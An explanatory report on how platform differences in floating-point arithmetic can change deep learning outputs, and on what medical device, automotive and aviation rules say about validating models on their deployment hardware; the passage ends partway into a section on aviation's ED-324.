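# Certifying deep learning in medical imaging and autonomous systems when results vary between computing platforms

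## Why one trained model can give different answers on different machines

Deep learning is a way of building software that learns most of its behaviour from examples. Hospitals use deep learning models to look for disease in scans, and developers of driverless cars and aircraft use them to find pedestrians or runways in camera images. Before such a product goes into use, its maker normally has to produce evidence that it is safe and works well enough. The maker often gathers that evidence on one computer, then sells a product that runs on another. The same model can produce slightly different numbers on the two computers, and occasionally a different answer.

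A model that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head may give a different answer for a new patient on a hospital workstation than it would have given on the server where it was trained. Suppose its developers train it on a research server with a large graphics processor (a GPU, a chip that does thousands of calculations at once). They then run it on 2,000 scans that radiologists have already labelled and count how many of the bleeds it finds. After this test, the company installs the model on the hospital workstation, which has a smaller chip of another make.

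Both machines use the same weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that the model learned in training, and copying them from one machine to another doesn't change them. The model also doesn't learn anything new in the hospital. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of digital health terms, calls such a model "locked", in contrast to one that has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data comes in. To read a scan, the computer passes the image through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and adds up the products.

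The server and the workstation differ in their platform, which is everything that carries out the arithmetic: the processor, the libraries of mathematical routines, the drivers, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the settings. The reference model is the model as the developers ran it on the server, and the deployed model is the same model after conversion and installation on the workstation. Many companies also convert the weights to a shorter number format during this process, which changes the model itself slightly, but the answers can differ even without that change.

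The regulator has seen results from the server. The FDA reviews companies' testing and "does not develop or test products itself", so if the company ran its 2,000 scans only on the server, nobody has evidence from the workstation.

In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one model twice on the same abdominal CT image, first in a standard research set-up and then split across two GPUs with software meant to speed it up. The model labelled the image an abdominal CT scan in the first run and a chest X-ray in the second. This shows that the platform alone can change the label. It is poor evidence of how often a hospital would see such a change, because the paper leaves open whether the researchers had altered the image slightly to provoke a disagreement, as they did in their other imaging tests.

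### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the size of the number and 23 for its digits. This gives about seven decimal digits of accuracy, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for the deep learning library PyTorch. When a result needs more digits than the format has, the processor rounds it to the nearest number that fits.

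Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In 32-bit arithmetic:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Around 100 million, the numbers that the format can hold are 8 apart. It can hold 99,999,992, 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, but not 100,000,001. In the first line, the processor adds 1 and rounds the result back down to 100,000,000, so the 1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

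That example is deliberately extreme. A white paper on floating point from the chip maker NVIDIA gives a milder one, using three numbers very slightly above 2, 1 and 8. Their exact sum is about 11.0000013. Adding the first two and then the third gives 11.0000019, while starting with the last two gives 11.0000010. Both answers are off, even though every step complied with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic that practically all processors follow.

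The longer the list of numbers being added, the more answers are possible. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an account of the problem in language models by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that cancel exactly to zero. Shuffling and adding them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

A neural network consists largely of sums like these. Each value that a layer produces may be the total of hundreds or thousands of products, which can reasonably be added in many ways. One chip might add them from first to last. Another might split the list in half, add the halves at the same time and combine the two totals, which is faster. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each individual addition and multiplication, so two machines that follow the same steps in the same order will get exactly the same result, according to NVIDIA. But *Numerical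 behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* notes that the standard does not prescribe the order in which to add up a long list.

The developer of the model doesn't usually choose the order either. On small processors of the kind found in phones and devices, the hardware and the software that runs the model settle it between them, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026). On GPUs, a library picks from a large stock of kernels, the low-level routines that each carry out one operation, and nothing obliges it to pick the same kernel for two designs of chip, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. (Different orders of addition are only one source of difference; a later section traces the others.)

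In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) squared 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01, and added up the squares. The exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and its successor, the H100, gave 0.99999905. They conclude that a trained model is in practice a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. This view is useful for certification because the function a developer tests may not be the one used on a patient.

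### When a small difference changes the decision

An error in the seventh decimal place is usually harmless. A classifier scores each class and picks the highest, so a small change in the scores doesn't alter its answer unless the top two classes are nearly tied.

It is possible to say exactly how near. Suppose that moving from the server to the workstation changes every score by at most d. Let the margin m be the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. In the worst case the leading score falls by d while the runner-up rises by d, so the gap shrinks by 2d:

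new gap ≥ m − 2d

The top class can change between machines only if its lead over the runner-up, m, is at most 2d, where d is the most any score can shift. Some products instead compare a single score with a fixed threshold, for instance flagging a scan when the score for bleeding exceeds 0.5. Because only the score can shift, the decision can change only if the score is within d of the threshold.

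Suppose each score can differ between the server and the workstation by at most d = 0.001, so the margin between two scores can shrink by at most 0.002. On one head scan, the server gives 0.620 for "bleed" and 0.380 for "no bleed", a margin of 0.240. Even in the worst case, the workstation gives 0.619 and 0.381 and still reports a bleed. On another scan, the server gives 0.5004 and 0.4996, a margin of only 0.0008. The workstation could give 0.4994 and 0.5006 and report no bleed. A flip is an input whose final decision changes when only the platform changes.

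A small margin makes a flip possible but not certain, since both scores may move in the same direction or hardly move. Real differences are often much smaller than 0.001. Slides for the conference talk *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) show a picture of a shirt that two Intel processors score at 0.98742348 and an AMD processor scores at 0.98742346. All three label it a shirt. For another input, the label is "Shirt" at 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "Coat" at 0.49999996 on the AMD processor.

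How much this matters depends on how many inputs are that close to a tie. Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed models on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different sets of output scores from the same model and input, yet flips on natural images were rare. They had earlier provoked flips by searching for synthetic inputs that fall between the decision boundaries of two platforms. The rarity of flips is less reassuring for a medical product than for a photo-sorting app, because small margins probably don't occur on scans at random. They are probably more common on faint or ambiguous findings, where a doctor has most use for a second opinion. Applying the rule also requires knowing d, and the largest difference a company saw on its 2,000 test scans is not a guaranteed limit for the next scan.

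### Three standards of sameness

Cross-platform consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same output for the same input on different platforms. It has at least three levels of strictness, so people who say that a model "gives the same result" on two machines may mean different things.

The strictest standard of reproducibility is bitwise identity, in which every bit of the output is equal. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model whose training outsiders can audit, counts a computation as reproducible only if it returns the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU. This is easy to test and the result is unambiguous, but the standard is hard to meet. PyTorch's developers do not guarantee bitwise identical results across platforms, or even across PyTorch releases.

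Numerical tolerance is looser: the outputs may differ up to an agreed limit. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, writes the limit as a formula. If y₁ and y₂ are the lists of outputs on two platforms, they count as compatible when

largest difference between y₁ and y₂ ≤ atol + rtol × largest value in y₂

where "largest" ignores signs, atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance that grows with the size of the outputs. Somebody has to choose both numbers, and a badly chosen pair will pass a model that misbehaves or fail one that is fine.

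Decision agreement is the share of inputs for which a product reports the same decision on two platforms, even if the scores differ. This measure is closest to what a patient or a passenger cares about.

If two machines produce bitwise identical scores, they also pass the tolerance and decision agreement tests, provided that the product turns scores into decisions the same way on both. But passing either of those two tests does not guarantee passing the other. The invented scores below illustrate this for bleeding, with a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.0001.

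| Server | Workstation | Same bits? | Within tolerance? | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.937000 | 0.937000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.937000 | 0.937002 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.500010 | 0.499990 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.937000 | 0.912000 | No | No | Yes |

The third row is the dangerous one because a company that checked only the tolerance would miss it. Li found a version of this problem in software that draws boxes around objects in an image. The raw outputs on two platforms agreed to within 0.00001, but the differences changed how the software ranked its candidate boxes, and so changed which boxes it kept. In the fourth row, no decision has changed, but a shift of 0.025 is far bigger than rounding normally produces at this precision. It may point to a mistake in the conversion that will change decisions on other scans.

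Equal accuracy on two platforms is a weaker guarantee than any of these, because the platforms can still disagree on individual patients. Suppose the server and the workstation each read the same 1,000 scans, one per patient, and each answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 950 of them. They could disagree on no patients or on as many as 100, depending on how many of their 50 mistakes they share.

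### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

Measurement laboratories have long distinguished repeatability from reproducibility, which are easy to confuse here. The Digital Medicine Society, using a definition from an FDA draft guidance, describes precision as the level of agreement between replicate measurements under specified conditions. Repeatability is agreement between results obtained again under the same conditions, while reproducibility is agreement between results when someone has deliberately changed the conditions by moving to another hospital, scanner or platform.

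A model can give identical results every time it runs on one machine and still give different results on another. Thinking Machines had a GPU multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. It also warns, about a similar calculation, that a different GPU or version of PyTorch may give another value, which will then be the same on every run. Results can also vary between runs on the same machine. Schlögl and colleagues found this in 39 of 99 outputs on GPUs, but saw no such variation on any of their 64 ordinary processors. A developer who runs the test set twice on the server and gets identical results therefore still doesn't know whether the workstation will give the same results.

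Accuracy, meaning whether the answer is right, is a separate matter. A model that misses the same small bleed on every machine is repeatable and reproducible but inaccurate. When two platforms disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. NVIDIA cautions programmers against assuming that a GPU is at fault whenever its result differs from an ordinary processor's. The workstation might even catch a bleed that the server missed, but the company's test results would still describe a different machine's behaviour.

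### What a certifier approves

Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product meets stated requirements. In the United States, for example, the FDA distinguishes approval from clearance for medical devices. The riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need approval, which requires the maker to show with valid scientific evidence that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. Makers of moderate-risk devices can usually seek clearance instead, by showing that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Because clearance rests on a comparison between two products, it does not show that the server and workstation versions of one product agree.

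An assurance case is the maker's written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the head-scan model, the top claim might be that the product is acceptably safe for helping emergency doctors to spot bleeding in adults. That claim rests on a second one, that the product finds a sufficient share of bleeds, which is supported by the results on 2,000 scans. But those results come from the reference model on the server, while the claims are about the deployed model on the workstation. The argument therefore also needs a claim that the workstation behaves enough like the server for the server's results to count, and evidence to support it.

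The central problem is deciding when evidence from one platform counts for another. If the two platforms produce bitwise identical outputs on every test scan, the test results carry over in full, but a later scan could still differ unless the design guarantees identical outputs. If the company can justify a bound d on how much any output score differs between platforms, the results carry over for every scan whose margin exceeds 2d, and only the remaining scans need further evidence. If it has only counted changed answers on a sample of scans, it has an estimate whose reliability depends on the sample. The company could also repeat the whole evaluation on the workstation, but it would face the same problem when the workstation is replaced.

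Some researchers prove mathematically that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs, which is stronger evidence than any number of test scans. But many such proofs assume that the network computes with exact numbers, whereas real machines round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of these proofs.

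## Medical device rules on repeatability, tested versions and hardware

The main US and EU rules on medical imaging software set no limit on how far a model's outputs may differ between the developer's computer and the hospital's. They require a company to validate a representative product and, in the EU, to state what hardware the software needs and cover that hardware in its evidence. An assessor has to work out how these general duties apply when the platform changes.

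The texts also differ in legal force. Laws are binding, while standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them, though a company that ignores a well-known standard will have to explain why. Guidance is a regulator's advice, and a company may take another approach if it still complies with the law.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the most detailed US text on AI models in medical devices. It is a draft guidance on what a company should include in its application to sell such a device. The guidance is non-binding, and "should" in it means "suggested or recommended, but not required".

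The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the fiscal 2027 list puts finalizing it among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The final wording may differ from what follows.

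**Tested and released versions.** The FDA asks for a software version history that includes any differences between the tested and released versions of the model, with an assessment of how they might affect safety and effectiveness. Its stated reason is to make sure that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data, although the request looks like what an assessor of cross-platform consistency needs.

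The draft also defines a model as "a mathematical construct", separate from the device that contains it. Under that definition, quantization produces a different model because storing the model's numbers in fewer bits changes them. Moving the same weights to another GPU arguably does not produce a different model, so a company could truthfully report no difference between the tested and released models even though their outputs differ.

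The draft's advice on study protocols may be more useful here. The FDA asks companies to describe how they will record the "version or state" of the device used for each patient. In the draft, "device" means the whole product, so a careful company would also record the processor, driver and library versions, although the FDA doesn't list them.

The FDA asks for study results to include an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". Devices that estimate a defined measurement, such as the diameter of a nodule, "may need" a precision study, which assesses both by repeating measurements on the same patient. The draft defines reproducibility to cover any "different, pre-specified conditions", so a company could choose different computing platforms as the conditions.

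The draft recommends analysing the results by variance components, which means splitting the total variation by its source. For a study that runs the same scans on several platforms, a simple version is:

total variance = variance between patients + variance between platforms + variance between repeat runs

The company would then report the standard deviation (SD) and the coefficient of variation, which is the SD as a percentage of the mean, for each patient. For example, if three platforms measure the same nodule on the same stored scan as 5.8, 6.0 and 6.2 mm, the mean is 6.0 mm, the SD is 0.2 mm and the coefficient of variation is 3.3%. Rounding alone would normally cause a much smaller spread.

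But if the product flags nodules of 6 mm or more, two of the platforms flag this patient and the third does not. The SD doesn't show how many patients have nodules close to 6 mm, so a precision study should also count the patients who are flagged on some platforms but not others. The draft doesn't ask for this count.

The FDA accepts that a precision study isn't feasible for some devices, for example because repeated use would expose patients to more radiation. This reason is weak for imaging software, which can be run again on a stored scan without another dose. The study also measures agreement between runs rather than accuracy, so it doesn't require a correct diagnosis for each scan and is fairly inexpensive.

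If users can configure the product, the FDA's draft asks for a description of every configurable element, such as alert thresholds, visual overlays and model parameters that change during use. It also recommends breaking down study results by the equipment that acquired the data and, "if applicable", by device configuration. The draft never defines "device configurations". An assessor could read the phrase as covering two supported GPUs, but a company could reasonably read it more narrowly, because the draft's examples all concern what a user sees or sets.

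The model description should cover inputs, outputs, architecture, parameters, and the processing before and after the model runs. The FDA wants enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The list doesn't include the number format, the compiler or the library that executes the model, so two engineers could follow the same description and build products that give different results on borderline scans.

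**Computing hardware.** A search of the full text finds only one item about the computer that runs the model. The sample model card, a short summary of a model for its users, has a line for "Computational Resources Required", to be included "when appropriate". In the FDA's completed example, for an invented heart-screening product, this line is blank.

The draft otherwise uses "hardware" for the machines that supply the input, for parts of the user interface, and in describing the risk of using a product with "unsupported input/hardware". It does not mention processors, GPUs or numerical precision. Its examples of what could degrade performance after sale include changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, but not a new driver or graphics card. The FDA covers much of the general software documentation in a separate guidance, so a company may still have to describe its computer elsewhere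 in the application.

### The binding US rule

The law behind this advice is the FDA's quality system regulation, Part 820 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For years it required companies to validate a design by "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". Since 2 February 2026, most of the regulation's content has come from ISO 13485:2016, an international quality management standard. The FDA adopted the standard into the rule, so it is binding on device makers in the United States.

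ISO 13485 requires a company to validate its design on representative product, which includes initial production units or their equivalents, and to record why it chose them. This requirement is probably the strongest legal argument in the United States for testing on the product's own platform. A company that ran its study only on a research server would have to explain why the server is equivalent to the workstation it sells. The standard doesn't define equivalence for computers, so the company could use any of the measures of sameness described earlier, from bitwise identity to decision agreement.

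The FDA generally does not assess compliance with the rule when reviewing applications for clearance, the usual route to market for moderate-risk devices. A company could therefore obtain clearance before anyone at the agency had read its reasons for treating the server as representative.

### European Union law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and has applied since 26 May 2021, with later deadlines for some older products. Software that provides information for diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body (an independent organization designated by a government) must assess it before sale.

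Section 17.1 of Annex I to the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The regulation doesn't define repeatability or set a numerical threshold for it. As measurement laboratories use the term, repeatability covers repeated runs on one workstation, not agreement between two kinds of workstation. The performance requirement is more helpful to an assessor, because the product has to perform as intended on every machine for which the manufacturer sells it.

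Section 17.4 requires the manufacturer to set out minimum requirements for hardware, computer networks and IT security, and these must also appear in the instructions for use. On its own, this only requires the manufacturer to inform the customer, which it could do by writing "a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory".

Annex II requires the technical documentation to include evidence that the manufacturer has validated the software as used in the finished device. This evidence must address "all of the different hardware configurations" and, where applicable, the operating systems identified in the information that the manufacturer supplies. Of all the texts in this section, this comes closest to directly requiring cross-platform evidence.

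The two provisions discourage a loose specification such as "a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory", because dozens of models meet it and more will go on sale after the company finishes its tests. If the company names three GPUs, it can test all three. Annex II doesn't define "address". A full clinical study on each machine would surely satisfy it, and a comparison of outputs on stored scans might, but a paragraph asserting that all GPUs are alike should not.

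The EU's AI Act separately imposes binding requirements on high-risk AI systems, which include any system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their life. It also requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The documentation must describe the hardware on which the provider intends the system to run.

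Consistency in Article 15 mainly means consistent accuracy over time, and two platforms can be equally accurate yet disagree about individual patients. The clause on inconsistencies gives an assessor a better basis for asking about these disagreements, but it sets no limit on them.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for high-risk systems in such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028. The exact date is in the Act's current consolidated text.

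### IEC 62304 and third-party libraries

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It is voluntary, but the Medical Device Regulation requires companies to develop software according to the state of the art, and companies commonly follow IEC 62304 to show that they do. The requirements below come from the 2006 edition as amended in 2015. A second edition has been in preparation, so a company should check which edition its regulator accepts. The FDA refers companies to its public database of recognized standards for this.

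The standard sorts software into three safety classes by the harm a failure could cause: class A for no injury, B for non-serious injury and C for death or serious injury. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, which suggests class C, although a company might argue for a lower class if a radiologist reads every scan independently.

Most of the code that executes a neural network comes from outside the company. The standard calls such code SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance", which includes generally available software that nobody developed for use in a medical device. PyTorch fits that description, and so do NVIDIA's GPU libraries and the runtimes that execute converted models. For software in classes B and C, the company must:

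- specify what the product needs each SOUP item to do, including its performance
- specify the hardware and software that the item itself needs in order to work
- record its name, manufacturer and exact version
- review the supplier's published list of known bugs for any that could create a hazard
- plan how to handle upgrades, patches and the end of the supplier's support.

The first duty is a natural place to set a numerical tolerance. A tester can check the requirement "On the 500 stored scans, no nodule score shall differ from the reference model's by more than 0.001", whereas almost any runtime would pass "The runtime shall execute the model". IEC 62304 requires the company to write down a requirement but doesn't demand that it include a tolerance. An assessor can still ask why the company left one out.

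Configuration management means tracking which version of each part goes into a release. The standard extends this to compilers and build settings that could affect the software, and requires the company to record how it built each release. This covers much of the platform but not all of it, because a GPU library can pick different kernels on two chip designs under the same version number. It is also unclear whether a graphics driver that the hospital installs counts as SOUP or as part of the hospital's equipment. It is safer to assume that the company should specify the driver version either way.

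In this standard, verification means showing with evidence that the software meets its written requirements. The company's test records must include the software version and the relevant hardware and software configuration, so an assessor can quite easily tell which machine a test ran on. But if the requirements don't include agreement with the reference model, the product can pass every test without anyone having compared it with that model.

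### Generative AI and answers that vary by design

The models discussed so far are meant to give one answer per scan. Generative AI, such as a language model that drafts radiology reports, often includes deliberate randomness, so the same input can produce different text on the same machine. An advisory committee has recommended to the FDA that companies characterize the repeatability and reproducibility of such products before selling them.

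On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and carries even less legal weight than a draft. The agency says it does not communicate even proposed expectations for evidence. In the paper, the FDA concedes that testing a representative sample may not be practical for these devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

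The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes ten elements for laboratory testing. One combines robustness, reliability and reproducibility, and covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions, changes in the order of inputs and long conversations, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). That summary does not include changes of processor. However, the discussion paper defines the target of evaluation as the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", which would favour testing on the product's own platform.

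Companies that rent a language model have a further problem, because the supplier may update the model or move it to other hardware. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA holds manufacturers responsible for evaluating the finished device, and asks how they could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

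Random outputs make differences between platforms harder to detect. Suppose that, for the same scan, a product recommends urgent follow-up in 48 of 50 runs on one server and in 41 of 50 on another. Comparing one run from each server can't establish whether the platforms differ, so the company has to compare the two frequencies and judge whether chance explains the gap. Testers can sometimes switch the randomness off, but they are then testing a configuration that will never be used on patients.

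### A checklist for a lung-nodule detector

A hypothetical company makes software that marks possible lung nodules on chest CT scans and measures their diameter. The company tested the reference model on a research server in 32-bit arithmetic. The deployed model uses 16-bit numbers and runs on hospital workstations. The manual specifies "a GPU with at least 8 GB of memory". The software is not generative, so the August 2026 paper doesn't apply.

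| Question | What the rules state | Status | What an assessor must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the released one? | Report differences between the two versions and assess their effect | US guidance (FDA draft) | The 16-bit conversion probably counts as a difference. A change of GPU alone may not. |
| Did the company validate the right product? | Validate representative product and record the reasons for choosing it | US law, through ISO 13485 | Whether the server is equivalent to the workstation |
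| Has it measured variation? | Evaluate repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate" | US guidance (FDA draft) | That platforms belong among the conditions, since rerunning stored scans is feasible |
| Is the output repeatable? | Design for repeatability, reliability and performance | EU law, Medical Device Regulation | How much variation is acceptable, and whether the duty extends across machines |
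| Does the customer know what hardware to use? | State minimum hardware requirements | EU law, Medical Device Regulation | Whether "at least 8 GB" is specific enough |
| Does the evidence cover that hardware? | Address all hardware configurations named in the product information | EU law, Medical Device Regulation | Which GPUs to test, and how thoroughly |
| Does the company control the runtime and GPU libraries? | Specify requirements, record versions and review known bugs | Standard, IEC 62304 | Whether the requirements should include a numerical tolerance, and whether the driver counts |
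| Will accuracy stay consistent? | Perform consistently throughout the product's life | EU law, AI Act, not yet applicable | Whether flips matter when overall accuracy is unchanged |

If the company's file contains the server study, the manual and a complete list of library versions, the assessor's strongest objection is under the EU rule on hardware configurations. The manual allows many GPUs, but the file has no results from any of them. In the United States, the assessor could ask why the company considers the server representative.

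The company might respond by listing only three GPUs in the manual and running 500 stored scans on each. If the results for two of those scans flip on one GPU, none of the rules in the table determines whether the product passes. The assessor would want to know whether the flips involve nodules that a radiologist would act on, and whether the company set its limit before it saw the results.

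## Road vehicle and aircraft standards on moving a model to its target computer

Car and aircraft makers have long written software on one computer and run it on another, so their standards give more guidance on changes of platform than the medical rules do. Under draft aviation guidance, a company should show that its trained model keeps its verified properties when it moves to the aircraft's computer. The main road standards address the problem indirectly, through tests on the car's own computer and checks on the tools that produced the code.

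Suppose a car maker has a model that detects pedestrians in camera images. The company trains and tests the model on a server in 32-bit arithmetic, then converts it to 8-bit integers for a small chip in the car. One pedestrian scores 0.52 on the server and 0.48 in the car. The detection threshold is 0.5, so the model misses her in the car.

### Faults, and unsafe behaviour without a fault

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, whether a part breaks or the design contains a mistake. It grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ASIL A to ASIL D, with the strictest requirements at D. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't detect a pedestrian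 against a low sun. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

Which standard covers the missed pedestrian depends on why her detection score fell. If a bug in the conversion tool lowered it, that is a fault, and ISO 26262 applies. If the tool and the chip worked as designed and the score fell because 8-bit numbers are coarse, ISO 21448 fits better. The company can make the second case a fault too by writing a numerical tolerance into its requirements. If no score may shift by more than 0.01, a shift of 0.04 breaks a requirement and is a fault, whatever caused it. Without a tolerance, the team responsible for each standard could reasonably believe that the other team should handle the missed detection.

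Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, allows a company to run some tests away from the car's chip. The company must then analyse how the test environment differs from the target environment, and use that analysis to specify further tests on the target. The standard gives processors with different word lengths as an example of such a difference. For the pedestrian detector, the analysis would also need to cover the number format, the libraries and the order in which each chip adds up long sums. Later in development, the company tests the complete embedded software in the target environment, for instance by connecting the car's real control unit to a simulated car.

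Part 6 also lists back-to-back comparison, which comes very close to checking cross-platform consistency. A tester gives the same inputs to a model and to the code generated from it, then compares the outputs. ISO 26262 recommends this method at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. The model is usually a control design that engineers have drawn in a program such as Simulink, but the method works equally well for a neural network. A company can leave out a highly recommended method if it gives a good reason, and the standard doesn't specify how closely the outputs must match.

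Part 8 deals with confidence in software tools. The company asks whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or hide one, and how likely someone is to notice. The answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A converter that turns 32-bit weights into 8-bit ones could introduce a fault. If the company reliably catches such faults by comparing outputs after every conversion, the converter can be rated level 1 and needs no qualification. If nobody checks its output, it will probably be rated level 3, and the company has to qualify it, for example by validating the tool. The company therefore has a practical reason to compare the deployed model with the reference model even where no rule requires it.

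### Standards written for AI and driverless vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which builds on both of these standards for vehicles that use AI. ISO wrote neither of the earlier standards mainly for neural networks. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, so it applies to the 8-bit pedestrian detector whichever of these is the cause.

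One of its clauses covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. This includes software such as PyTorch and the converters used after it, which a company might otherwise treat as research tools outside the safety process. ISO publishes the scope and table of contents for free but sells the text, so readers can't tell from the free material how much evidence the clause requires. A worked use case from BSI is of limited help here because it excludes faults of the execution platform. A company that followed it would still have to write its own argument about the car's chip.

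UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case, its name for an assurance case, and lists the topics the case must address, including machine learning, tools and bought-in components, but it doesn't prescribe tests or pass marks. The car maker could claim that the chip detects pedestrians as well as the server does and support the claim with a back-to-back comparison, a full repeat of its tests or a mathematical bound. An assessor would judge whether the evidence is good enough. This flexibility suits a new technology, but even a long safety case may omit the change of platform if the company never considered it.

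### The UN regulation on automated driving

Like IEC 62304, these standards are voluntary. Binding international rules for fully driverless systems are newer. WP.29, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations, adopted the first of them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The forum adopted two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, can also use it.

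Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation yet binds a car maker by itself. Member countries of the agreement behind Regulation No. 185 have six months from formal notification to object, so the regulation could not have entered into force by early December 2026. Countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation must start their own process of adopting it but don't have to complete it.

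According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of WP.29's March 2026 session, the drafts relied more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and the monitoring of vehicles in use than "on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". UN News (2026) reports that the maker must also show that its test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria. Under the draft reviewed in the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), authorities would judge whether the test environments and evidence are suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

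A simulation's credibility is usually judged by how closely its roads and sensors resemble real ones. But the simulator also has to run the model, often on large GPUs in a data centre. If the pedestrian detector covers a million simulated miles in 32-bit arithmetic, the results describe the reference model, however realistic the roads are. An authority could reasonably use the credibility criteria to ask which computer ran the model and whether the model would have detected the same pedestrians on the car's chip. None of these summaries mentions a specific test of this, so a maker shouldn't count on the authority to raise it.

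### Whether ED-324 is out, and what it covers

EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, a US-based engineering society, are still developing aviation's main standard for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

ED-324 does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) also lists it as under development. Earlier targets have slipped. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

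Aviation sorts failures by severity into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, while a catastrophic one typically destroys the aircraft. The more severe the failure, the higher the development assurance level, from D for minor up to A for catastrophic. The draft that the committee presented only goes up to level C, which corresponds to major failures. A company must first assess what would happen if the function failed, and it can't use the standard if the function needs level A or B.

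The draft also covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change afterwards. It might well cover a model that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to a pilot, but almost certainly not one that lands a passenger aircraft with nobody supervising it.

### The two Vs

Engineers often draw the development of safety-critical software as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. ED-324 joins two of these Vs into a W.

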